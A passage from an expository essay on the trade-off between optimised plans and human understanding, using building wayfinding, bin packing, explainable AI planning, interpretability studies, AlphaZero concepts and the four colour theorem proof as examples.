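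Little had some sympathy for managers who rejected models. He pointed out that they have to answer for what happens, so it is hardly surprising if they prefer a rough analysis they can understand to a sophisticated one whose assumptions they can't see.

Gene Woolsey, who taught at the Colorado School of Mines, is credited with the best-known version of this idea, that people would sooner live with a problem they can't solve than accept a solution they can't understand. Writers usually cite *Operations Research for Immediate Application: A Quick and Dirty Manual*, which he published with H. S. Swanson in 1975, though the wording varies and some versions mention only managers. Woolsey had plenty of experience getting solutions accepted. His students had to carry out projects for real organisations, and any who saved a company a million dollars within a year received a diamond stickpin, according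 to INFORMS, the field's professional society, which puts the total savings at more than $820 million.

Woolsey's saying doesn't fit the evidence very well as a general claim about people. Tapestry's allocators preferred the solution they couldn't understand, and so did many of the people who forecast demand in Haubitz and colleagues' study. But the allocators had colleagues who vouched for the model, and the forecasters had only a small bonus at stake. A manager deciding whether a whole company should depend on an algorithm may have no one to vouch for it and more at stake, and she will have to explain herself if it fails. The saying could easily be truer of her than of the people who carry out her plans.

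## Buildings that people have to find their way around

A pupil on her first day at Simon's school would see only the building, not the floor plan or its score. She would get neither the instruction a packer gets nor the recommendation a store manager gets. She would have to work out where things are as she walked around, and she would be late for lunch if she made a mistake.

### What makes a building usable

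The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which covers buildings as well as software, defines usability as how far particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals, such as reaching the right room. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort and other resources used. Satisfaction is how far people's physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product, so the same building can be usable for staff but not for visitors.

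The length of the shortest route only partly determines how far people walk in a building. Suppose the walk from a clinic's entrance to its X-ray room is 40 metres in a compact layout and 60 metres in a plainer one. A third of first-time visitors to the compact clinic take a wrong turn that adds 90 metres, while nobody gets lost in the plainer one. Newcomers then walk 70 metres on average in the compact layout, 10 more than in the plainer one, while staff who know the way walk 20 metres less. A program that calculates walking distance from the shortest route will choose the compact layout regardless of who will use the clinic. Even measuring how far visitors actually walk could mislead the designers, because someone who gives up after 30 metres and goes home lowers the average.

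### Judging a layout from the inside

Researchers at University College London developed *space syntax*, a set of methods that treat a building or town as a network of connected spaces. A space's *connectivity* is the number of other spaces it connects to directly. Its *integration* depends on how close it is to all the others, counting steps from one space to the next. People in a room can see its connections but not its integration, because most of the building is out of sight. Hillier, in *Space is the machine*, calls a layout *intelligible* to the extent that the connections people can see from each space are a good guide to its integration.

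To measure this in a small building, count each room's doors, work out its mean distance in steps from all the other rooms, and correlate the two. (Hillier also adjusts the distances for the number of spaces, which isn't necessary for comparing layouts of the same size.) If k is a room's number of doors and d its mean distance, the squared correlation is

$$r^2 = \frac{\left(\sum (k-\bar{k})(d-\bar{d})\right)^2}{\sum (k-\bar{k})^2\,\sum (d-\bar{d})^2}$$

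where the bars mark averages over all the rooms. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship.

In a seven-room building where one hub has a door to each of the other six rooms, the hub's mean distance to the others is 1 step. Each other room has one door. It is one step from the hub and two from the remaining five rooms, so its mean distance is 11/6, or 1.83. The room with more doors has the shorter mean distance, and r² between the number of doors and mean distance is 1.

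In a second building, the hub opens onto two side rooms and the first of four rooms in a chain:

| Room | Doors | Mean distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3 | 2.00 |
| Each side room | 1 | 2.83 |
| First room of the chain | 2 | 1.83 |
| Second | 2 | 2.00 |
| Third | 2 | 2.50 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3.33 |

Here r² is (−2.05)² / (3.43 × 1.86), or about 0.66. The hub has the most doors, but the first room of the chain is more central. A visitor in a room with two doors can't tell from the doors whether she is in the most central room of the building or near the far end.

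Suppose a builder adds a door between the two side rooms. The average distance between rooms falls from 2.48 steps to 2.43, but r² also falls, from 0.66 to 0.54. The side rooms now have as many doors as the middle of the chain, although they are almost as remote as before. A program designed only to shorten walks would add the door and make the building less intelligible by this measure.

One extra door would not make anyone get lost in seven rooms. Nor does the first building's perfect score guarantee that people can find their way around it. If its six doors look alike, a visitor in the hub may not know which one she came in by. *Mean Aggregate Isovist Cascade Analysis; a temporal approach to spatial analysis* similarly warns that simple layouts can have indistinct features that disorient people. In one of Hillier's imaginary examples, even a regular street grid on a redevelopment site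 made the surrounding area less intelligible, because the designer had paid too little attention to how it joined the streets around it.

### Looking for DVDs in Seattle

The Seattle Central Library opened in 2004, won awards and soon became known for confusing its visitors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Getting Lost in Buildings* explains that people expect the floors of a building to be similar, but the library's first five levels all differ and even the outside walls don't necessarily line up. Long escalators skip some floors. The non-fiction books fill a continuous spiral of shelves four storeys high. Notre Dame Magazine reports that most signs there show visitors where they are in the Dewey book classification system rather than where they are in the building.

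Carlson, Hoelscher and colleagues argue in *Getting lost in buildings* (2010) that people get lost through a combination of the building's structure, their *cognitive map* (mental picture) of it, and their abilities and strategies. For example, someone leaving a doctor's office may have memorised the turns she took on the way in, and must now reverse them. If she noticed objects instead, she can walk from one to the next, but only while she can see one she recognises. In a building with an obvious structure and long lines of sight, she barely needs a cognitive map. The Association for Psychological Science adds that architects may have unusually strong spatial skills, which could make it hard for them to foresee where other people will get lost.

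Kuliga, Nelligan and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Individual Differences and Building Complexity in Wayfinding*, tested how well space syntax predicts such trouble. They asked 59 first-time visitors to find four places in the library without using the lifts or asking for directions. The researchers expected trips to be easier between central, visible places and on a single floor. The participants disagreed about which were hard:

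| Destination | Predicted rank (1 = easiest) | Participants' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Children's restrooms | 1 | 1 |
| A Sherlock Holmes book | 2 | 3 |
| Non-fiction DVDs | 3 | 4 |
| Meeting room 6 | 4 | 2 |

Of the four trips, the one to the meeting room had the smallest detours relative to the shortest route. The room was expected to be the hardest to find, because it was in a remote spot on another floor and the best staircase was out of sight. The most common mistake was to ride a bright yellow escalator past the right floor, but people could see a way down from there, so the mistake added little to the trip.

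The non-fiction DVDs were one floor above the starting point, which had plenty of signs and a visible way up. But participants went to the floor with the fiction DVDs, apparently because they expected to find all the DVDs together. Nothing there showed them whether they were in the wrong section or on the wrong floor, and to get back they had to climb several floors with disorienting turns. A network of spaces and sightlines doesn't include where people expect DVDs to be or how easily they can recover from a mistake.

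The researchers also couldn't divide people into good and bad navigators. Those who made long detours on one trip didn't tend to make them on the others, and people's ratings of their own sense of direction had no detectable relationship with how well they did.

The measures worked better for the building as a whole. The library scored lower for intelligibility than buildings in earlier wayfinding studies, which fits its reputation, and Kuliga and colleagues cite several studies in which space syntax predicted where people walk and how they choose their routes. Space syntax may well help a designer compare two buildings or guess which corridors will be busy, but it is much less reliable for predicting which trips will go wrong. Four trips in one very unusual library are not enough to settle this, and the researchers worked out their explanations only after seeing the results.

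The library also shows why the definition needs to include satisfaction separately. Some visitors find the building exhilarating and others distressing, and *Aesthetic and emotional appraisal of the Seattle Public Library* notes that it has received both high praise and strong criticism. Someone who came to explore might enjoy a wrong turn that would make another visitor late for a meeting.

### What the care-home study assumed

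Getting lost is a much more serious problem in a care home. Carta and colleagues based their design criteria on research into buildings for people with dementia, although they did not aim to help this group specifically. Each unit was to have fewer than 13 bedrooms, a kitchen that residents could use, a separate dining room and several lounges of different sizes. They built these requirements into the starting layouts, so the program only had to shorten distances.

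Carta and colleagues' simulation did cover part of wayfinding, since the simulated residents headed for common rooms they could see. None of them reached the kitchen in the original building, but many did in the new one because the program had put the kitchen entrance at the corner of two corridors. The paper cites evidence that people find their way better when they can see the common rooms directly, so this placement may be an advantage.

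But they assumed that seeing a room would help residents find it, and did not measure whether anyone knew where they were. The simulated residents set out from their bedrooms and never had to find their way back. The trip back could be harder, especially because the new plan scatters the bedrooms instead of grouping them. A resident might find her door more easily with a lounge beside it, or might walk past it because she expects to see other bedrooms nearby.

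The shape of the corridors could matter too. The paper cites a study of 105 care-home residents, who were better oriented in homes with L-shaped, H-shaped or square layouts than in those with ordinary corridor designs. The program's hallways have none of these shapes, and Carta and colleagues leave comparing straight and curved routes to future work.

### One more term in the objective

The obvious way to make buildings easier to find your way around is to include this in the objective, but designers of layout programs have long rewarded simpler properties. *Automated architectural space layout planning using a physics-inspired generative design framework* (2024), for instance, treats the total length of pathways as an important objective for houses. *LabBuilder* (2026), a program for laying out laboratories, checks whether every path is reachable and adjusts the layout until every path passes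 or it runs out of attempts. A layout that passes this check won't have a bench blocking a door, but a newcomer could still have trouble finding the door.

In *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed four collections of real floor plans from 15 countries and found that living rooms and other shared spaces were typically the most central in each collection. A program trained on real Chinese homes kept this order in the floor plans it generated, but the shared spaces' lead in centrality was 46 per cent smaller than in the real homes.

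To correct this, they trained five such programs with a reward for making the living room more integrated than any other room. With that reward alone, a program could score well by expanding the floor area, so they added a penalty for doing that. The new plans came closer to real homes, by 27 per cent on one measure and 32 per cent on another. A central living room may make a home easier to understand, but both measures compare floor plans with other floor plans and don't test whether people can find their way around.

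Someone who thinks people don't need to understand optimised plans could welcome this work. They could argue that if people get lost in a building, the objective used to design it was incomplete, just as the van's objective was when it left out waiting at the hotel. On this view, the designers should add a term for how easy the building is to understand and run the program again.

According to this reply, a building can indeed fail because its occupants can't form a picture of it, however short the walks are. But the pupil only has to understand the building, not the reasoning behind its plan. She needs to know that she can go round by the courtyard to the gym if the corridor is closed, but not why the gym is there. A program could in principle design a school that every child finds easy to get around but no architect can explain, and that school would still succeed in daily use.

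The right term is hard to find. A program that maximised the correlation between doors and distances might give every school a hub with a ring of identical doors, and Jiang and colleagues' experience with floor area shows that searches readily find such shortcuts. Designers could instead have people walk through virtual versions of the best few layouts before building one. This tests the building without requiring anyone to understand the plan, but whoever runs the test still needs to know something about how people get lost in order to choose suitable participants and tasks. The Seattle library, for example, might have passed if it had been tested only on architects looking for the children's restrooms.

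They also have to decide whether to make being easy to understand a constraint, as a building code does with escape routes. Otherwise the program may put the emergency department where visitors struggle to find it, because that layout shortens nurses' walks. A hospital might sensibly require that nine in ten first-time visitors find the department without help, even if the layout then scores worse on other measures.

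### Signs and practice

A building that is hard to picture can still work if people don't have to picture it to find their way. A visitor can follow signs to the X-ray room, just as a new driver follows her list of stops, and putting up signs is cheaper than moving walls.

Signs don't always make up for a confusing layout. UXPA's *Lost in Space* describes a maritime museum so hard to reach that someone put up signs to it and others warning people off the wrong path. There were so many that people walked in circles trying to decide which to follow, and some took a path that a sign had warned them against. In Seattle, people who looked at more signs made longer detours on two of the four trips. The signs may not have misled them, since people who are lost have more reason to look for signs.

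Practice can help more. Suppose that for her first 20 trips, a new nurse in the example clinic goes wrong as often as a visitor does. By then she will have walked about 200 metres further than in the plainer layout, and she will make that up in her next ten trips. An odd but compact layout could therefore suit a school, where pupils make the same trips for years, much better than a clinic where most patients come once. ISO lists learning, regular use and infrequent use as separate things to consider. Care home residents may live there for years, but those with dementia may be unable to learn a new layout however often they walk through it.

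Practice also teaches people the routes they use, which may not include the one they need in an emergency. A teacher who has left by the same door for ten years may not know where to go when smoke fills the corridor leading to it. An exit she can see from her classroom would help her more than that practice.

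## Finding plans that people can understand, and what that costs

Pupils can learn an odd building by walking through it for years, but a warehouse planner who gets a new packing list every morning has no time to get used to it. If she needs to understand the list, she can accept a simpler one or ask for an explanation of the best one. She might also learn enough from the computer to see for herself why its lists work.

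### An easy rule for packing

Suppose she has items of sizes 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and two bins that hold 10 each. The objective is to pack as much as possible. An easy rule is to take the items from largest to smallest and put each into the first bin with room for it:

| Item | First bin holds | Second bin holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
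| 2 | 9 (no room) | 9 (no room) |

The easy rule packs 18 out of 20 and leaves out a 2. The optimal plan packs all 20 by putting 5, 3 and 2 in one bin and 4, 4 and 2 in the other. A planner who insists on the easy rule therefore packs 10 per cent less.

The *price of understandability* is the share of the best possible score that people give up in order to have a plan they can understand. If S* is the best possible score and S is the best score among the plans they can understand, the price is

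$$\frac{S^{*} - S}{S^{*}}$$

When the objective is to minimise a cost, the price is the extra cost as a share of the lowest possible cost. The van driver who always went to the nearest place she hadn't visited took 28 minutes instead of 26, so her rule had a price of nearly 8 per cent.

How far a rule falls short of the best plan can change from day to day. If the 3 in the example were a 4, the largest-first rule would pack 19, and no other plan could pack more. With a single bin of 10 and items of 6, 5 and 5, the rule would pack only the 6. The two 5s would fill the bin, so the rule would pack 40 per cent less than the best plan.

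A planner can work out the most she could be giving up by choosing an understandable plan, even if she doesn't know the optimal one. Two bins that hold 10 each can't hold more than 20 in total, so if she has packed 18, she is giving up at most 10 per cent. For harder problems, a certificate gives a similar upper limit.

How much is lost by choosing a plan people can understand also depends on who those people are. The optimal plan here has a simple explanation. The 5 and the 3 are the only odd sizes, so a bin can't reach exactly 10 unless it holds both of them or neither. Someone who knows this can also predict what would happen if the 3 became a 4: the bin with the 5 in it could hold at most 9. She understands the optimal plan, so nothing is lost, but for a colleague who understands only the largest-first rule the loss is 10 per cent.

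### Choosing between equally good plans

When several plans share the best score, a planner can pick the one that is easiest to understand without lowering the score. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Dominik Pegler and colleagues studied what makes one such plan easier to understand than another. They used packing problems like the one above, with four to six bins and seven to nine items. Participants first solved seven problems themselves and learned whether their answers were optimal. They then saw pairs of optimal solutions to the same problem and chose which was easier to understand.

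After an exploratory study, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and repeated the experiment with new participants. They recruited 87 people online and kept the data from 73. Three properties predicted which solution people would choose.

One property was how close a solution was to the one a largest-first rule gives, which the researchers measured by counting the placements they would have to add or remove to turn one into the other. The optimal plan in the example is five changes away from the easy one. Moving a 4 from the first bin to the second and the 3 the other way takes two changes each, and adding the leftover 2 takes one. Another property was having simple bins, which roughly means bins that hold few items and are either nearly full or nearly empty. The last was whether the display showed the bins and items in order of size.

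When the two solutions were equally complex, people chose the one on the right about 45 per cent of the time. The table shows what happened when the one on the right was more complex by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between pairs:

| What made the right-hand solution more complex | Fall in the odds of choosing it | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Further from the largest-first rule | 27% | 37% |
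| More complicated bins | 21% | 39% |
| Less orderly display | 31% | 36% |

These effects are reliable but modest. The measures explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the rest, since 64 of the 73 participants gave consistent answers when the researchers checked whether someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

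A more serious limitation is that participants only judged which solution was easier to understand, and nobody tested whether they understood it. People often think they understand bicycles and helicopters when they don't, so they could easily be wrong about packing plans too. They could also have chosen the tidier picture because it looks nicer. Pegler and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that future studies ask people to finish a half-completed solution, find errors in one, or adapt one to new requirements.

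Still, a firm loses nothing by using these results to choose between equally good plans, and it can sort the display of any plan without changing the plan. But a plan that resembles a familiar rule may mislead people about why it is good. They may think an item is in the first bin because it was the next largest, when it is there because its size is odd.

### A few plans and a rule for choosing between them

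Planners who use optimisation software also complain that it can produce a completely different plan when circumstances change. Goerigk and Hartisch propose choosing a handful of plans in advance, along with a few yes-or-no questions that determine which one to use. The computer selects the questions and plans together to do as well as possible on average over the situations the firm expects.

Here is how this could work for the van's four-stop round, with invented frequencies:

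| Situation | Days in 100 | Best route (minutes) | Usual order (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 80 | 26 | 26 |
| Road between hotel and school closed | 10 | 34 | 36 |
| School cancels | 10 | 22 | 24 |

The driver averages 26.4 minutes if she chooses the best route every day, and 26.8 minutes, or 1.5 per cent more, if she always keeps the usual order. If she asks only whether the road is closed, and has a second plan for when it is, she averages 26.6 minutes, which is less than 1 per cent above the best. If she also asks whether the school has cancelled, she matches the best average of 26.4 minutes.

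In experiments on finding shortest paths, with both artificial and real data, Goerigk and Hartisch found that the loss in plan quality from using such rules can be very small. One reason may be that, as in the van example, the usual plan can be only slightly worse than the best one on an unusual day. The loss could be much larger if small changes called for very different plans. If any of the seven roads in the van's town could close, there would be 128 combinations of open and closed roads, but two yes-or-no questions can distinguish only four cases.

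Such a rule lets people predict tomorrow's plan, which would help workers who want to know when they will work weekends. People may still not know the reasons for the plan. A driver who follows the rule is in the same position as the relief driver with printed instructions for every closure. Goerigk and Hartisch don't claim that people can understand how the computer chose the rule.

People who work near a robot may need to know even less, such as where it is going. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a way to find *legible* plans, which make the robot's goal easy to recognise. They assume that an observer judges each possible goal by how sensible the robot's actions would be if it were pursuing that goal. For each goal g, the program calculates

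$$R_g = \frac{\text{cost of the best plan for } g}{\text{cost of the best plan for } g \text{ that includes the robot's actions so far}}$$

If all the goals seemed equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for g is then proportional to e^(R/τ). A smaller τ makes the observer more confident.

Suppose a warehouse robot could be heading for either of two shelves, each 10 metres away along the same corridor. While it is in the corridor, R is 1 for both, so the observer gives each shelf a 50 per cent chance. If it takes a side aisle instead, the whole route is 12 metres to the left shelf and 20 to the right, so R is 0.83 for the left and 0.5 for the right. With τ at 0.1, the observer is now 97 per cent sure that the robot is going to the left shelf, but the journey there is 20 per cent longer. Persiani and Hellström found that plans generally become less efficient as they become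 more legible, and that some tasks leave much less room for improvement than others.

### Why this and not that?

The van's new driver wondered why the bakery came last when it was only four minutes from the depot. She had an alternative in mind, and a *contrastive explanation* compares the plan with such an alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns a question like hers into an extra constraint:

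1. The driver asks why the van doesn't go to the bakery first.
2. The program adds the constraint that the bakery must come first, and solves the problem again.
3. The best route is now bakery, clinic, hotel, school, which takes 28 minutes.
4. The program compares this with the original 26 minutes and tells her that her idea would add two minutes.

This shows her how much time her idea would add, but not why. To find the cause, the program can drop conditions from the problem until the difference disappears. If the clinic had no deadline, the van could drive the loop in reverse, starting at the bakery, and take 26 minutes. So starting at the bakery lengthens the route because the clinic needs its delivery within 15 minutes.

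Dropping other conditions might also remove the difference. If every road took no time, both routes would take zero minutes, but that would be a useless explanation. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to separate such cases. The first is the share of the difference that disappears. The second is the proportional change in the original plan's quality, measured here by travel time. Dropping the deadline removes the whole two-minute difference and leaves the original time at 26 minutes, so the scores are 1 and 0. Making the roads instantaneous also removes the whole difference, but it cuts the original time to zero, so both scores are 1.

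The driver could ask many other questions in this way. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) covers questions about why an action appears in a plan at all, why it doesn't come earlier or later, and why it happens so often. These plans are for systems in which some quantities, such as the water level in a tank, change continuously. A program may fail to find a plan that fits the user's alternative because none exists or because the search wasn't good enough. Sarwar therefore adds a method for proving, within set limits, that no such plan exists. Even when the program finds one, it may be only the best plan the search found, and a longer search might have shown that the user's idea was as good as the original.

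### How people explain plans

Krarup and colleagues wanted to know whether people explain plans in a similar way. They gave 20 people four planning tasks, such as delivering meat before it spoils. For each task, participants saw the optimal plan, then explained why an added constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference, for example by saying that the new plan had more steps.

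In 94 per cent of the explanations, the researchers found at least one condition they could drop. They counted 265 such conditions, and dropping the condition removed the whole difference in 60 per cent of cases. It had no effect on the difference in 48 cases, more than half of which came from one question about a satellite with two cameras. Several people thought that using both cameras took longer because the second one had to warm up and calibrate, but the satellite could do that while it was busy with something else. So people can give a plausible but false explanation of a plan even when they have a full description of the task.

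*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) tested the effect of receiving explanations, whereas the previous study was about the explanations people give. Its program explains a route across a map by finding the smallest change to the map that would make the user's preferred route the best one. In one example, the preferred route would have been best if two staircases had been easy ground. Similarly, the van's driver could be told that the plan would be just as good with the bakery first if the clinic would wait 19 minutes instead of 15.

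The 19 participants, who all had experience of planning software, guessed which of two routes was quicker. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation. The median score was 80 per cent when the program showed them one smallest change, and about 65 per cent when it showed only how long each route took.

Some questions had several equally small answers, and one had 27. When people saw all of them, the median was again about 65 per cent, perhaps because there was too much to take in. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so these differences could be due to chance. But the study measured whether people could make correct predictions, which is better evidence of understanding than whether they felt satisfied.

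A contrastive explanation can tell a driver why a stop comes where it does and what would have to change for it to move. But if she asks about one stop at a time, she may get a separate reason for each and still not see how the stops fit together, which she would need to understand when the hotel road closes. The method also requires her to have an alternative in mind. Goerigk and Hartisch think this is unlikely in a complex problem, where a confused user may not know what other plans were possible.

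### Correcting a mistaken belief

A plan can look wrong to someone who misunderstands the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this will find the step pointless. Telling her that the robot can't move with its arm out is enough to explain the step.

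*Model reconciliation* finds such corrections automatically. The program has its own model of the task and an estimate of what the user believes about it. If the plan is already optimal according to the user's beliefs, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, the program looks for the smallest set of true corrections that would make it optimal:

$$\min |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, H+E) = C^{*}(H+E)$$

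Here π is the plan, H is what the user believes, and E is the set of corrections. C is the plan's cost according to her corrected beliefs, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan according to those beliefs.

Suppose the van's driver hasn't heard that the road between the hotel and the school is closed. The program's plan is to visit the hotel, the clinic, the bakery and then the school, which takes 34 minutes. She thinks this is absurd, because she knows a route that takes 26. Telling her that the road is closed is enough for her to see the plan as optimal. She may also be wrong about where the van gets its fuel, but the explanation doesn't need to include that.

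Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested this in a mock search and rescue, described in a second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Twenty-seven participants played a commander whose map of a building was out of date, because rubble had blocked some paths and others had opened up. A robot with an accurate map proposed a plan, and the participants had to judge whether it was the best one. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. Those who asked usually judged correctly.

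The robot could also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that looked right on the commander's old map. The study compared the average costs:

| Robot's plan | Cost | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the true map | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | 0 |

By these figures, a plan that needed no explanation cost about 190 per cent more than the best one, and the compromise cost about 55 per cent more. These estimates are rough because the averages don't all come from the same maps. Even so, telling the commander about two or three blocked corridors looks far better than sending the robot on a journey that costs nearly three times as much. The costlier plan didn't always satisfy people either, since participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map.

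The same paper describes a study in which people played the robot and had to explain its plans. Most listed every difference between the two maps. When the researchers told another group to use as little information as possible, most gave only the corrections the commander needed. But there can be more than one smallest set of corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users don't value these sets equally, even when they are equivalent in theory.

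Model reconciliation has a more basic limitation. Correcting people's beliefs helps when a plan puzzles them because they lack a fact, but not when the problem is too complicated for them. The 2017 paper assumes that a user with correct beliefs can work out the best plan as well as the computer can. But the warehouse planner who put a 4 in with the 5 knew the size of every item and had no false belief to correct. A driver with 40 stops may have a perfect map and still be unable to compare 10⁴⁷ routes.

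### When an explanation hides a mistake

An explanation should also help people notice when the computer is wrong, but it can make that harder. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied whether the model appeared to use two or eight facts about each apartment, and whether people could see the formula.

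People who saw the two-fact model with its formula were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction of $1.5 million was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the simpler formula hardly corrected it, estimating $1.48 million on average.

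A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the researchers no longer found the difference. In the fourth, the difference disappeared when the researchers showed people a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who could see the formula may have missed the extra bathrooms because they had too much information to take in. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments didn't measure what people paid attention to.

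Tapestry's allocators made the opposite mistake when they overruled a formula that was doing better than they were. In both cases, being able to read the formula didn't help people judge when to trust it. The apartment experiments were about prices rather than plans, but a dispatcher following the reasons for a route could also fail to notice that it goes through Saturday's market. Firms could try the two remedies that seemed to work in those experiments, which are asking the dispatcher what she expects before showing her the plan and flagging anything unusual in it.

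### Teaching people what the machine found

Donald Michie, who wanted programs to stay within the human window, also proposed in 1988 that the best machine learning programs should be able to teach people what they had learned, so that people would do better than if they had studied the data by themselves. He called this *ultra-strong* machine learning.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned his standard into an experiment. To measure understanding, they borrowed the reading comprehension test that schools use. A person studies a short computer program and then answers questions about what follows from it. The program's comprehensibility is the average share of questions that people answer correctly.

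In one of their examples, a relation called p1 holds between two people if the first is the father or mother of the second. Another relation, p, holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some third person, and between that person and Y. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p holds between John and Harry. The relation p means "grandparent", although the program doesn't contain that word. Someone who can read every line but hasn't grasped how the lines fit together may get John and Harry's case wrong.

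Muggleton and colleagues found that people's scores depended on how complex a program was and on whether it contained relations without meaningful names. They then tested a learning system called Metagol against Michie's standard. Participants couldn't work out a relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition Metagol had learned. Some ideas are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use. The reason for the optimal packing plan may be one of them, since many people would never think of looking for odd sizes but could use the idea as soon as they heard it.

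These were small logical definitions, and a plan with thousands of parts may not have a definition that short. Chess is a harder test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

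Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things about chess that people don't know but can grasp. This is encouraging, especially compared with Walter Browne's experience. After a week of preparation, he played only slightly better against the queen-versus-rook table.

But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement might have come from practice. Solving positions that illustrate a concept doesn't show that a player will recognise it in a real game or win more often. All four were also among the best players in the world, so a club player might get nothing from the same lesson. The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it tested only concepts that the researchers had extracted. Some of the remaining knowledge may be as hard to summarise as the table.

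When teaching works, it gives people more than an explanation of one plan does. A player who has learned a concept can use it in a new position without asking the computer, much as the experienced driver could rearrange his round when a road closed. She still can't be sure that her move is the best one without a proof or a very thorough search.

### What understanding costs over a year

A firm that chooses a simpler plan loses a little every time it uses the plan. If it explains the best plan instead, it spends time only when somebody asks. Teaching takes longer, but the firm has to do it only once for each person.

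Suppose the best 40-stop round takes 300 minutes, and the best round that the driver can understand takes 5 per cent longer. The simpler round adds 15 minutes a day, or about 62 hours over 250 working days. Keeping the best round and spending five minutes explaining it on each of the 40 days when the driver has a question takes a little over three hours. A two-day course takes about 15 hours in the first year and nothing after that. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of developing the explanations or the course, which could be large for a firm with only one van.

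The easiest option can be the wrong one. A five-minute explanation is no use to a teacher who has to get 30 children out of a burning building. She needs a layout she already understands, and that may be worth making everyone walk a little further on ordinary days. Similarly, a training course makes little sense in a warehouse where most people leave after a month.

People also don't all need to understand the plan equally well. Alibaba's packers worked faster with better instructions and no explanation. The van firm could send only its dispatcher on the course, because she has to change the rounds when a road closes. It could give the drivers a list of stops and her phone number.

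## Mathematics, where understanding is part of the aim

Only one dispatcher at the van firm needs to understand the plan, because the customers just want their deliveries. Mathematicians who ask whether a conjecture is true usually also want to know why, so a computer proof that nobody can follow may give them only part of what they want. They have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem.

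### Four colours are enough

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two countries with a shared border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

Kempe's approach was sound, though. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because you could take that country out, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if this smallest map can't contain it. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so Kempe only had to show that all such countries were reducible, but he made a mistake in the case of five neighbours.

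Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to verify that each was reducible.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what "proof" means. In his account, people find a traditional proof convincing, can survey it from beginning to end, and could in principle write it out in formal logic. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof, so mathematicians have to trust the machine, much as scientists trust an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martians who so admired a mathematician called Simon that they began to accept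 "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought people had much better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but that relying on a computer added the same kind of step to a proof.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking it. People need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but it doesn't have to be surveyable to be one. Similarly, using a calculator to add up a long column of figures doesn't make it a new kind of sum. Kempe's mistake supports Teller, because anyone could survey Kempe's argument and it was still wrong.

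Even if Teller is right, people can be sure that a theorem is true and still not know why. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, wrote that the controversy reflected a desire to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about it. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. In a passage that Terence Tao quotes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Thurston denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota".

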